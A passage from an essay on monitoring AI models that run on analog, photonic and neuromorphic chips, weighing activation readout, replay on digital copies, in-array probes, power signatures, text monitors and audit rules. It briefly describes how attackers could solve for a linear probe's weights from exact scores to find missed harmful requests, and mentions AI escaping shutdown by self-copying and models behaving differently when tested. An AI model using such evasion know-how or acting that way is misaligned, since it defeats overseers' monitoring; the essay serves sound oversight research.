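As analog chips become more efficient, replay takes more energy relative to running the chip. If an analog chip used a hundredth of the energy per token that replay takes, replaying 1% of tokens would double total energy use. That total would still be a fiftieth of the energy needed to replay every token.

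### The chance of catching a bad event

If the operator chooses conversations at random and *k* of them contain a bad event, the chance of replaying at least one of those is

$$P=1-(1-s)^k$$

| Share replayed | 1 bad event | 10 bad events | 100 bad events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | More than 99.9% |

Replaying 1% of requests on the digital copy works well against recurring problems, such as a faulty update or a user who sends hundreds of harmful requests, although it takes 299 events to reach a 95% chance of replaying at least one. It is almost useless against a single catastrophic request, which has only a 1% chance of being replayed.

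These figures also assume that the monitor detects every bad event in the replayed traffic. If it detects only a fraction *p* of them, *s* becomes *s* × *p*. At the 43% detection rate of McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, replaying 1% of the traffic gives a 35% chance of detecting at least one of 100 bad events, instead of 63%.

An operator can catch more bad conversations by choosing which ones to replay. Suppose a text filter that uses little compute flags 1% of conversations, and these include half of the bad ones. Replaying the flagged conversations uses about as much energy as replaying a random 1%, but raises the chance of replaying any given bad conversation from 1% to 50%. The operator should still replay some others at random, because the filter may miss whole categories of harm. Users and the model also mustn't be able to predict which conversations the operator will replay.

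An investigation or a decision to suspend an account can wait until a GPU is free at night. But to block harmful answers, the operator would have to replay every conversation and hold back each answer until the copy had finished. This would raise *s* to 100%, and users would lose much of the speed that is a main attraction of a chip like NorthPole. If an agent can send money or delete files, checking its actions the next morning may be too late.

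### When no faithful copy exists

The first premise can also fail, most obviously when a chip learns during use and its weights drift from the developer's. Kashif and colleagues warn that microscopic differences in weights can change the dynamics of an entire neuromorphic network. If so, even a recent snapshot of the chip's weights could be misleading.

On a digital chip with a deterministic learning rule, the copy could learn alongside the original. It would have to process every input in the same order, because skipping one would leave it with different weights. Replaying a random 1% of conversations would work only if the operator also saved the weights often enough to reconstruct them as they were at the time of each one.

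Weights trained on an analog device may be of little use on other hardware, even if they exist as digital settings. Suppose a task needs a weight of 2, but a flaw in one chip multiplies every weight by 0.8. Training on that chip would set the weight to 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A digital copy that uses 2.5 would have a weight 25% too high, and a second chip that multiplies every weight by 1.1 would produce 2.75.

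In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the term "mortal computation" for computation whose learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Such computation dies with its hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because any suitable machine can run it. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) connects the idea to systems that learn while they work, in which hardware and software are no longer clearly separate.

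Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's mortal computation. On the first, it is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. Someone who measured the factor of 0.8 could add it to the copy and get the right answer. On the second, the computation uses properties of the hardware that go beyond what a standard digital computer does, so even complete measurements might not yield a faithful copy. The flaws described so far in analog chips fit the first reading. They are hard to copy because a large model could need billions of measurements, which would have to be repeated as the devices drift.

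Some research would make copies harder to obtain. Ulmann and colleagues describe on-device continual learning and self-calibration as ways to keep an analog network accurate without frequent conversion to digital. A chip using these methods would expose fewer activations and also diverge from any copy made at the factory, so an operator would lose both direct readout and replay.

### Physics-aware training

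Physics-aware training, which Wright and colleagues introduced, produces a digital model of the hardware as a by-product. It applies to physical systems that weren't designed to do a neural network's arithmetic. They trained a laser pulse passing through a crystal, a circuit with one transistor and a vibrating metal plate. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The physical system receives an input along with its adjustable settings, and produces an output.
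2. A computer compares this output with the correct one.
3. A digital model of the system estimates how each setting affected the error.
4. The computer adjusts the settings, and the process repeats.

The digital model only has to give roughly the right direction for each adjustment, because the real system supplies the outputs. The digital models of the crystal and the circuit were neural networks trained on measured inputs and outputs. Their typical error per output number was 1 to 2% for the crystal and 5 to 10% for the circuit. A simpler model of the plate was off by about 1%.

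Wright and colleagues trained the crystal network entirely inside its digital model, which had an error of 1 to 2%, and then moved the settings to the real crystal. The crystal classified at most about 40% of spoken vowels correctly, compared with 93% after physics-aware training. Errors in the simulation build up from layer to layer, and the gap between the simulation and the crystal grows as training proceeds. Replaying inputs through a digital model of a finished network should be less demanding because the settings no longer change, but errors would still build up across layers.

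During training, measurements prevent this build-up, because the digital model receives the measured output of each layer as the input to the next. An overseer could do the same during use only by reading the layers, and if the chip allows that, a copy is much less necessary. The digital model also describes only the input and output of each physical layer, so its own hidden units don't have to correspond to anything inside the crystal.

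Other training methods need no digital model. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) calls the digital model the "Achilles heel" of physics-aware training, because it slows training and uses power and memory. If these methods succeed, developers will have less reason to build a digital model that overseers could also use.

### Does simulation make separate safety work unnecessary?

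Rager and Webster consider the objection that, if conventional computers can simulate neuromorphic hardware, existing safety research will carry over and the hardware needs no special attention. They reply briefly that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible, that physics-aware training doesn't map directly onto deep neural networks, and that even a perfect simulation would require new interpretability methods.

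Rager and Webster's first reply is convincing for nanowire networks, their main subject, because nobody knows how the wires are connected. It doesn't apply to NorthPole, whose language models also run on GPUs. The second reply is only partly right. Wright and colleagues note that their trained system can be analysed as a network of digital neural networks, which might help to explain what it has learned. Rager and Webster themselves expect the external computer used in training to be a useful reference for understanding nanowires.

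Their third reply holds even if simulation comes to require little compute. A perfect simulation of a nanowire network would show an overseer the current at every junction, but no one yet knows which patterns of current to look for. A transformer on an analog or photonic chip doesn't have this problem, because its digital copy is also a transformer, and probes and sparse autoencoders already work on those. The objection is therefore strongest for chips that run models developed on GPUs, and weakest for hardware that learns through its own physical processes.

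## Monitoring without exporting activations

If a chip exposes no activations and a digital copy is too slow or too different, an operator can still have the chip run the detector and export only a score, or monitor what the model writes and does.

### A probe in an extra column

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, and one column of a crossbar computes such a sum. If an array already receives the activations as its inputs, the probe needs only one more column.

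The second layer of the toy network receives the stream (1, 5) and multiplies it by two columns of weights, (−2, 1) and (1, −1). A third column could hold the toy probe's weights, (−1, 1). At 1 microampere per unit, its positive devices would deliver 5 microamperes and its negative devices 1, for a net total of 4. The probe's constant, −2, needs no device, because the chip can compare the total with 2 instead of comparing the score with zero. The total of 4 is above 2 and would raise an alarm, while the stream (3, 4), from the other input, would total only 1 and raise none.

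A stream of 4,096 numbers spans eight arrays of 512 rows, so the probe would need a column in each array and eight conversions per token. A small digital circuit can then add the partial totals and pool the scores over tokens. Reading the whole stream would take 4,096 conversions per token. The probe's conversions may have to be more precise, but by Murmann's formula, eight conversions at 13 effective bits use about 0.55 nanojoules, while 4,096 at 8 bits use about 3.6.

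More elaborate probes need more columns. An attention probe needs two, one for each of its lists of weights. The probes in *Beyond Linear Probes*, by Oldfield and colleagues, add terms to a linear score, each a dot product raised to a power. Each dot product could have its own column, and digital logic could compute the powers. The paper reports that, on some models, these probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear ones for particular categories of harmful prompt.

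Operators may also want to run many probes at once. *GateWatch* (2026) stress-tests 1,000 monitors together. The monitors are made of readable Boolean rules and run beside a model on digital hardware without storing full activation sequences. On the analog chip above, 1,000 linear probes at one layer would need 8,000 conversions per token, about twice as many as exporting the activations. Exporting takes fewer conversions once there are more than 512 probes.

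### Experiments with extra columns and stored patterns

Engineers already use extra columns to catch hardware faults. *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (Parrini, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a check column stores the sum of the weights in each row. For the toy network's second layer, the check column would hold (−1, 0). Given the stream (1, 5), it outputs −1, which equals the sum of the layer's real outputs, 3 and −4. If a fault turned the 3 into 3.5, the check column's output would no longer match that sum.

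In simulations on image classifiers, the full version detected 96% to more than 99.9% of errors, depending on the memory technology. It needed 112 to 225% more memory cells, partly because it includes entire redundant arrays. This check would not flag a harmful request that the chip processes correctly.

*Dynamic neural network with memristive CIM and CAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest physical experiment to a probe in an array. The network recognises handwritten digits on a memristor chip, which stores weights as conductances. After each block of layers, the system averages the activations into a short vector and applies it to a second array, which holds one typical vector for each digit. The currents from that array show how similar the new vector is to each stored one. If one match is close enough, the network outputs that digit and skips the remaining blocks.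 This cut computation by 48%, and accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 96.5% for software that used the same coarse weights and ran every block.

The team estimates that the comparison itself used 77 picojoules and the conversions around it used about 45,500. Together they came to only 2% of the system's energy. But the chip digitises the activations before averaging them, so the experiment supports the idea that an array can detect patterns, but not that it can do so without readout. Nobody appears to have built an analog column that detects harmful intent.

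### Reach, errors and updates

An extra column can compute a probe only if the activation vector reaches its array. In most transformers, each block normalises the residual stream before multiplying it by weights, so developers would have to train the probe on the normalised values. In the mixture-of-experts design from Rensselaer and IBM, a column in one expert would not receive the tokens sent to other experts. However, the residual stream in that design is digital, so ordinary digital circuits could compute the probe instead.

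The probe column would be more useful in a network like IBM's keyword network, whose hidden layers exist only as pulses. The last tile receives the second hidden layer and sends 12 keyword scores to an output pad. A probe column in that tile could add a 13th number to the output without sending the hidden layer anywhere else.

A probe stored as a column in the array is subject to the array's errors. Zhang and colleagues measured write noise of 15% on their chip. If 4,096 probe weights each had a random error of that size, an example with a 1% margin would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misclassified. But a chip's write errors are the same for every input, so a probe that misclassified one conversation would repeat the mistake on similar ones. Drift would also affect the probe. A fault that distorts the array's inputs would corrupt both the model and the probe, so the operator would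 need a separate check, such as a checksum.

Updating a probe is slower on an analog chip than on a GPU, where a new probe is a file of a few kilobytes. The operator has to reprogram the devices in the probe's column, which introduces new errors, so the threshold must also be reset. On a chip with one model built into its circuits, a probe built in the same way could never be changed. Model updates wouldn't make it outdated, because the model is fixed too, but attackers who found a way past the probe could keep using that method for the life of the chip.

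### Signatures in current and power

Some detectors replace the probe's weighted sum with a total that the hardware already produces. Moitra and Panda (2021) simulated one in *DetectX* to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err. The detector adds the magnitudes of all the column currents in the network's first layer, so outputs of 3 and −4 give 7. Altered images tend to give a larger sum, but in an ordinary network the sums for altered and unaltered images overlap too much for reliable detection. Moitra and Panda therefore trained the network to push the sums apart, then froze the first layer and trained the rest to recover accuracy.

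| Image set | AUROC across attacks | Ordinary network's accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with DetectX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.895–1.0 | 87% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98–1.0 | 60.2% | 50.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.65–1.0 | 53.5% | 42.2% |

The detector used between a tenth and a twenty-fifth of the energy of detectors based on neural networks. But it works on the converters' output, so the chip still digitises every column of the first layer. The main results also assume memory devices that don't vary, and detection was worse in simulations with variation.

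A single total is a poor substitute for a probe on a language model. The streams (1, 5) and (5, 1) both add up to 6, but the toy probe scores them 2 and −6. Moitra and Panda had to train their network to make the total informative, which lowered its accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points. Harmful intent usually depends on how words combine, and the first layer of a language model captures little of that.

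A record of a chip's power draw over time can be used to detect adversarial inputs. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the power that two digital microcontrollers drew while running small image and speech classifiers. For each class, they stored a typical power trace from unaltered inputs. If the classifier labels a new image as a 6, the detector compares the image's trace with the stored trace for 6 and raises an alarm if the match is improbably poor. Across 318,400 tests, the detector missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. Running the detector on the same microcontroller added about 1.6 milliseconds to an inference that took just under 1 millisecond.

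The method needs new reference traces for each device and model, and a language model has no short list of classes to store traces for. An alarm also doesn't identify its cause, which could be an attack, ageing hardware or a modified model. The method might therefore be more useful for detecting tampering than for judging requests.

On analog chips, power traces can reveal a lot about the input. In a simulation, *PowerGAN* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed brain scans from the power use of the tiles that processed them, even with noise at 20% of the strongest signal. The reconstructions preserved tumours and large structures, but left out some folds of the brain and added false ones. The attack had far more data than a single power total, because the first layer scans the image patch by patch, giving two readings at each of 65,536 positions.

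A comparable record for a language model might be no easier to collect than activations. A model with 8 billion weights fills about 30,500 512-by-512 arrays. Taking one power reading per array for each token would produce more than seven times as many numbers as the residual stream contains after one layer. The operator would also have to protect these records, since they could expose users' private data.

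### Text, actions and written reasoning

Monitoring what a model writes and does requires no special hardware. A text monitor reads prompts and answers, and an action monitor checks the commands an agent runs or the files it opens. An operator can also hold back an irreversible action, such as a payment, until a monitor or a person approves it. A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though this reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes.

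How much an operator loses by relying on text depends on the task and the quality of the text monitor. Gao compared monitors that used only visible information with ones that also used activations.

| What the monitor predicts | False-alarm target | Caught from visible information | Caught with activations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 5% | 38% | 64% |
| A request is high-stakes | 10% | 67% | 74% |
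| The model will refuse | 5% | 61% | 72% |
| The model will refuse | 10% | 74% | 78% |
| An agent will carry out a malicious instruction | 5% | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |
| An agent will carry out a malicious instruction | 10% | 22 of 38 | 22 of 38 |

The largest gain came against the weakest text monitor, which used only word features. For refusals and malicious instructions, the text monitor also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion weights. In a fourth test, with a web-browsing agent, activations raised AUROC by 0.02. That gain could be due to chance, as could the gain on high-stakes requests at the 10% target. The agent tests were too small to rule out a benefit from activations.

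Gao also explains why text could be enough in principle. On a deterministic machine, the model's input determines its activations, so a monitor with the whole input and unlimited computing power could work out anything a probe reads, for example by running a digital copy of the model. The argument doesn't fully apply to a noisy analog chip, because its activations also depend on errors that can't be worked out from the input.

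In practice, much of a probe's benefit is that it saves compute. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language-model monitor beat either one alone, except when the monitor was Llama-3.3-70B, which used the most compute of those they tested. Where the language model was the better monitor, adding the probe typically gave the same performance with a half to a third of the compute. An operator who can't read a chip's activations could often match that performance by running a larger text monitor. The results in *Telling FIBS* suggest that sabotage and deception may be exceptions.

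### How the substitutes serve the four uses

| Use | Probe in the array | Current or power signature | Text and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detection | Yes, for properties chosen in advance | Shown for adversarial inputs to small classifiers | Yes, usually with more computing |
| Incident investigation | Saved scores only | May show that something unusual happened | A full record of what the model wrote and did |
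| Exploratory interpretability | No | No | Behaviour only |
| Causal experiments | No | No | Changes to the input only |

An operator could save every score from a probe in the array for investigations, because a score takes 1 or 2 bytes per token, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the stream after one layer. But the scores measure only what the developers trained the probe to detect. A text log is more flexible, since investigators can search it again with a new question or a better monitor.

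Exploration requires the whole activation vector, which extra columns could supply only very slowly. A column with a weight of 1 for one activation and 0 for all the others outputs that activation alone. With one spare column in each of the eight arrays, reading all 4,096 activations would take 512 rounds of reprogramming the columns and rerunning the same text. That might be tolerable for a single sentence, but not for the billion tokens that training a sparse autoencoder may require.

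None of these methods can directly change an activation. Researchers can reword a prompt and see whether the answer changes, but the new wording alters many internal states at once. Changing only one of them still requires write access or a digital copy.

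## Arguments for and against requiring access in chip design

A legislature or a standards body could require chipmakers to build readout into any chip that runs neural networks. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. Nobody can add readout to a finished chip.
2. Some kinds of oversight need readout.
3. Substitutes, such as a digital copy, fail in cases that people can identify beforehand.
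4. Readout costs little enough to be worth having.

The second premise is the easiest to defend, because exploratory research and causal experiments need some source of activations. But all four premises have to hold for the same chip, and they often don't.

| Chip | Can software add readout later? | Overhead of readout | Would a digital copy do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole cards running a language model | Yes, through the host's memory | About 1.3% of transfer capacity | Yes |
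| One digital chip that holds a whole network and outputs only the answer | Only if the chip has an output route | Probably small | Yes, except for blocking answers at once |
| IBM's 2023 analog chip running the keyword network | Perhaps, through spare output pads | Up to about 60% more energy | Probably, with some error |
| Projected photonic network with 256 channels | No | Over half as much energy again | Probably, with some error |
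| Nanowire network | No | Unknown, perhaps prohibitive | No |

When activations are already digital, reading them tends to take few resources, and software can often do it without a new rule. Where only the designer can provide readout, it may use up much of the energy that the chip was meant to save. The best candidate for a requirement is a digital chip with no output route for its hidden activations, because its designers could add one at low cost but nobody could add one after the chip is made.

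Substitutes for reading activations fail most clearly when a chip learns during use, has weights that work only with its own physical flaws, or takes in a sensor signal that nobody digitises. Today such chips mostly run small networks that could do limited harm, which weakens the case for a general access requirement.

Long development times strengthen the first premise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop governance functions for AI chips, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. A regulator who acted only once the need was obvious could therefore wait 5.5 to 8 years for results.

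In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) respond to similar delays by instead favouring methods that work on existing chips, because the stock of chips without governance functions keeps growing. This argument is weaker for analog and photonic chips, because there are few in use to retrofit.

### What existing proposals would build in

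The closest proposals would put governance functions into chips, but none would require activation readout. Kashif and colleagues suggest protected areas for audit logs, traceability mechanisms and fixed ceilings on energy use. They don't specify what the logs should record, but the logs could hold activations or a probe's scores. They also want authorities to classify chips by how governable they are, for example by whether the weights are fixed, change continuously or depend on analog states. A rule requiring readout would need a similar classification to define which chips it covers.

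O'Gara and colleagues describe four functions from an August 2024 workshop. Chips could report what computation they performed, show which other chips they are connected to, prove their location, or stop working without a valid licence. To report its computation, a chip would measure its activity in a protected area and sign the result with a private key that the chip's owner can't read. A regulator could use the matching public key to check that the report came from that chip and that nobody had edited it.

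A chip could sign a probe's scores in the same way, so that an operator couldn't alter them before an audit. But the signature would show only where a score came from, so if drift had made an analog probe inaccurate, the chip would still sign the wrong score.

Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, from billing records to off-switches built into chips. It doesn't systematically cover neuromorphic, optical or quantum hardware, and it leaves out the costs of chip area, power and manufacturing. Ansari also finds almost no work on governing inference, the stage at which activation monitors run. A regulator who wanted a readout rule for photonic chips would find little in this literature about whether the rule is feasible or what it would cost.

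A purely digital addition might use only a small share of a chip's transistors. Ansari describes a design by Petrie for security blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand of them would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against tampering and against attackers who infer secrets from power use. An analog readout would also need converters, whose size is harder to express as a transistor count.

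### Two standards for test access

Electronics firms faced a comparable loss of access in the 1980s. They had tested circuit boards by pressing an array of metal probes, called a "bed of nails", against the connections between chips. As boards shrank, many connections became too small or too deeply buried to touch. In 1985 several European and North American companies formed the Joint Test Action Group to solve this problem. IEEE, a professional body that issues technical standards, adopted their solution in 1990 as standard 1149.1.

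The boundary scan standard moves the test points into the chips. According to *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* (1994), a small cell at each input and output of a chip can record or set the value there. In test mode the cells form a chain, and a clock moves the values along it and out through a single pin. The arrangement needs only four signals.

MCADCafe's *14.2 Boundary-Scan Test* describes boundary scan as making a chip more expensive and complex, and possibly slower, to reduce the cost of testing the chip and the system around it. Many firms accepted this trade-off, and by 1994 the standard had the support of 22 makers of custom chips, 24 makers of standard components and 12 makers of programmable chips. One user reported that boundary scan cut the time needed to find assembly faults in a prototype from six weeks to two days. *A Look at Boundary Scan* also credits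 standardisation, which let chips, testers and design software from different companies work together.

The same port can reach chains of storage elements inside a chip, so it might allow activations to be read without added hardware, but it is a serial port and too slow for live monitoring. One layer's activations for one token, at 4,096 numbers of 8 bits each, take up 32,768 bits. At an assumed 10 million bits per second, reading them takes 3.3 milliseconds, during which Taalas's HC1 would generate about 56 tokens. An investigator could still wait the 13 seconds needed to read one layer for a 4,000-token conversation. A port on the chip may also be unreachable in the finished product, as on the compact NorthPole board.

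Analog circuits have their own standard, 1149.4, which dates from 1999. It adds a set of switches at each analog pin and two shared wires, called buses, that run through the chip. One bus delivers a test current or voltage, and the other carries the response to an instrument outside the chip. Parker explains in *IEEE 1149.4* that the chip contains part of the tester's wiring and the measurement happens outside it, so the chip doesn't capture voltages and shift them out as bits.

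Sunter, Osseiran and colleagues report in *Status of IEEE Testability Standards 1149.4, 1532 and 1149.6* that measurements over the test bus can be accurate to better than 1% with the right technique. That would be good enough for many probes. But the test signals are typically below 10 kilohertz. One cycle at 10 kilohertz lasts 100 microseconds, long enough for IBM's keyword network to process about 40 recordings. The bus would therefore suit calibration better than monitoring, unless designers built a much faster version.

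Few manufacturers adopted the IEEE 1149.4 standard for mixed-signal test buses. In 2004 Sunter and colleagues knew of several test chips and a few products that used it, but only one general-purpose chip was available to anyone, and only as a sample. They suggested that analog designers either hadn't heard of the standard or feared that it would harm performance, and that it seemed expensive. Only one supplier of the relevant design software supported it. *Current State of the Mixed-Signal Test Bus 1149.4* (Hannu, Häkkinen and colleagues, 2012) reported that the standard still "has not gained high usage" in electronics manufacturing, even though no alternative could directly replace it. IEEE (2024) has since approved a revision.

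Supporters of a readout rule could take the low adoption of IEEE 1149.4, the test-access standard for analog circuits, as evidence that analog chipmakers won't provide access voluntarily. Opponents could reply that the engineers who knew the circuits best judged the access not worth adding. The digital standard spread without a legal mandate because the firms that bought chips also saved money on testing. Activation readout mostly benefits overseers and the public, so buyers have less reason to ask for it, and the low adoption of 1149.4 suggests that publishing a standard wouldn't be enough.

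### What a readout port can leak

A port that exports activations can also expose the model's weights. Suppose someone can choose the toy network's inputs and read its first layer before ReLU. The input (1, 2) gives (−1, 3) and the input (2, 1) gives (1, 3). If the top row of weights is (*a*, *b*), then

$$a+2b=-1,\qquad 2a+b=1$$

and the only solution is *a* = 1, *b* = −1. The same method gives (1, 1) for the bottom row, so two readings reveal all four weights. In general, a layer with *n* inputs takes *n* independent readings. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, that could be a single long conversation, although noise would make more readings necessary.

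Reading the residual stream only after each complete layer makes it harder to recover the model's weights from its activations, because attention and nonlinear steps come between the readings. If the model is open, its weights aren't secret anyway. Users' data remain sensitive whether or not the model is open, because activations carry information about the text that produced them.

Exporting only a probe's score would leak much less, but it isn't entirely safe. Attackers who run an open model can compute its activations for any text. Each exact score then gives them one equation for the probe's weights and constant, so about 4,097 independent scores are enough to work out a linear probe on 4,096 activations. The attackers could then search for harmful requests that the probe misses.

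Chipmakers can reduce these risks by encrypting the output, limiting who can unlock the port and exporting pooled verdicts instead of raw scores. They could also make a few research units with full readout and sell ordinary units without it. Separate research units would suit digital chips with fixed weights better than analog chips, whose programming errors differ from unit to unit.

Existing debugging features are a poor starting point for a secure port. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they weren't designed to resist tampering. Signed firmware and a secure start-up process may be enough against a commercial operator. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter the circuits of individual chips, but could hardly do so for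 thousands. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering detectable rather than impossible.

Requiring access also carries a political risk. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a hardware backdoor that let government agencies access voice communications. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. A readout port that only the operator can unlock would be less alarming, but an outside auditor would need the operator's cooperation.

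### Immature technology and small firms

Ansari argues that governments should fund research into immature mechanisms before passing laws that depend on them, since rules that nobody can enforce damage the regulator's credibility. O'Gara and colleagues agree that the research can't wait for a crisis, and they want it to produce tools that governments can later decide whether to use.

This objection is strong for activation readout. There is no published test of a safety probe on analog hardware, so a regulator couldn't say how accurate a reading has to be or which layer it should come from. Early designs are the easiest to change, which favors acting soon, but an early rule could also lock in a useless readout point. Funding the missing experiments and building prototypes with more readout than commercial chips would make it possible to require access later without imposing a rule now.

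Requiring readout would also cost small firms more per chip, because the design work and certification cost the same however many chips a firm sells. If they came to $2 million, a firm selling a million chips would pay $2 per chip, while a firm selling 10,000 would pay $200. Kashif and colleagues point out that neuromorphic chips come from small production runs with high engineering costs, and that makers must pay for certification again in every jurisdiction that demands it. They expect the requirement to lead to fewer suppliers, higher prices and slower adoption of the energy-saving hardware that policymakers want. GPU makers would have almost nothing to add, so the rule could protect the largest firms from new competitors.

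Exempting low-risk chips would help. O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware and leave out chips such as gaming GPUs. But this approach would also exempt most small chips that learn in homes or process raw sensor signals, which are among the chips for which a digital copy works least well. A regulator could instead base the exemption on how a chip is used, exempting a learning chip in a toy but not one that controls a vehicle.

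### Is analog AI safer because it is hard to copy?

Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Analog AI* that analog systems could be safer than digital ones in some respects. An advanced AI might copy itself to other machines to avoid being switched off, and analog weights are much harder to move between devices. Analog hardware also tends to suit one task, which limits what the system can do outside it. Differences between devices make it harder to merge several systems, or to train many copies in parallel and pool what they learn. They conclude that analog AI seems safer for work where dangerous capabilities might emerge, such as advanced robotics or research towards general AI.

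Kiener and colleagues consider digital systems easier to oversee than analog ones because digital behaviour is reproducible, logs are consistent, and operators can more easily notice problems and intervene. Analog behaviour may vary between devices and change with conditions, so operators need to check and recalibrate the systems more often. Kiener and colleagues hope that future brain-like systems made of distinct modules would be easier to understand as a whole, even if their individual signals remained obscure.

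The argument that models on these chips are hard to copy applies to fewer systems than it may seem. The flash-memory cluster of Feng and colleagues ran language models that already existed as ordinary files, so an escaping model would only need to copy its file. The cluster also ran several different models, which shows that analog hardware need not be limited to a narrow task. The noise-tolerant training that Büchel and colleagues tested is meant to make one set of weights work on many chips.

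If a model's weights work on only one device, the model is hard to copy, which limits its ability to escape. But this also means its computation can't be replayed faithfully elsewhere, so built-in readout is more valuable. Readout could also make the model easier to copy, because someone who read enough inputs and outputs of each layer could solve for its effective weights, including the effects of hardware flaws, and build a digital copy. Exporting only a probe's result would preserve more of the safety benefit of being hard to copy than exporting whole activation vectors.

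### Specifying a circuit or a result

O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting governance functions too closely to today's most common chips. A readout rule that specifies a circuit could have this problem. The rule could instead specify what the finished system must achieve and let engineers decide how.

| | Rule that specifies a circuit | Rule that specifies a result |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An 8-bit converter and an output route after every layer | The system catches 40% of harmful test conversations while flagging at most 1% of harmless ones |
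| How an inspector checks it | By examining the design | By testing finished units |
| Chip with a digital residual stream | The maker may add converters that nobody needs | The operator can copy numbers that already exist |
| Photonic chip that uses phase | Power readings may comply but miss the phase | The system fails if the missing phase matters |
| Spiking chip | It is unclear what counts as a layer | Any signal that works is acceptable |
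| Questions that arise after an incident | The stored readings may help | The rule guarantees nothing |

The example result is close to what the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues achieved on high-stakes conversations. This kind of rule adapts better to new hardware, but a text monitor could satisfy it without access to activations. That is reasonable if the goal is detection. For investigators to be able to examine a model's internal state, the rule has to require that too, for example by making the operator supply the residual stream for a logged conversation within a day, to a stated accuracy.

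An inspector could check the accuracy of such readings only by comparing them with what the chip computed, which is impossible if no unit of that chip has internal readout. Even a rule about results may therefore require the maker to build a few units with internal readout for testing. On analog hardware, testing those units could establish the typical error but not the error of each chip in service.

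A more modest design rule would require chipmakers to describe the access a chip provides instead of adding a circuit for it. IEEE standard 1687, now inactive, took this approach. It specifies how to describe and reach the instruments inside a chip without defining the instruments themselves. IEEE's *Standard for Describing Analog Test Access and Control*, still in development, would extend the approach to analog circuits and could cover testing of chips in use.

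The maker of an AI chip could list every point where an intermediate value is digital, its number format, and any way software can read it. The list could also identify values that exist only as currents, light or spikes. Preparing it would take engineering time but no chip area or extra power, and an overseer could use it to tell whether missing activations are unavailable from the chip or being withheld.

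## Access as a condition of purchase or use

A buyer can refuse a system that auditors can't examine, and a regulator can forbid its use for risky purposes. Neither has to tell a chipmaker which circuits to build. But both have to decide what auditors need to see, and researchers disagree about whether inputs and outputs are enough.

### Are inputs and outputs enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs will miss serious problems. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so tests can reveal a failure but can't establish that none exists. Developers who know the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. These auditors also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the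 model or a filter refused a request.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations or output probabilities | Depends on the information; probabilities can guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis, but not to copy the weights | Attacks that use gradients, interpretability, fine-tuning |
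| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | The same, plus copying |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Tracing a problem to a developer's decision |

One example is a model that may flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare answers, while one who can read activations can also try to train a classifier that tells conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier succeeds, that is stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model doesn't adapt. The inference is weaker on an analog chip, because a classifier can also fail when the readings are too noisy. The auditor should therefore first check that the same readings reveal some property the model is known to represent.

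Most of these techniques require access to the model but not to the chip it runs on. An auditor can compute gradients (which show how small changes to an input or weight would change the output) or fine-tune the model on a GPU, even if the public version runs on a different chip. So the argument supports access to a digital copy more strongly than it supports readout from the chip, and readout adds evidence only where the chip and the copy differ.

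Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have black-box access in every case and more access only when a particular question requires it. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, while access to the weights also lets the auditor inspect every part. Black-box access exposes fewer trade secrets and takes fewer resources. It also stays the same when the developer changes the model's design, which is an advantage with unusual hardware because one set of test questions works on a GPU, a photonic chip and a flash-memory cluster.

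Cen and Alur also describe black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for a model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it, or for a chip that has drifted or learned since the audit.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots and often need supplementing. They propose deciding how much more access to grant by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The law sets what the auditor presumes and how often the verdict may be wrong, and statistics then determine the evidence required. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations go badly. About 3,000 random conversations without a failure are enough, because at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of seeing none would be just under 5%. If the limit is 1 in 10 million,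 the auditor needs about 30 million clean conversations, and evidence from inside the model becomes more attractive. Random conversations also reveal little about the risk from attackers, who search for failures.

### What EU law requires

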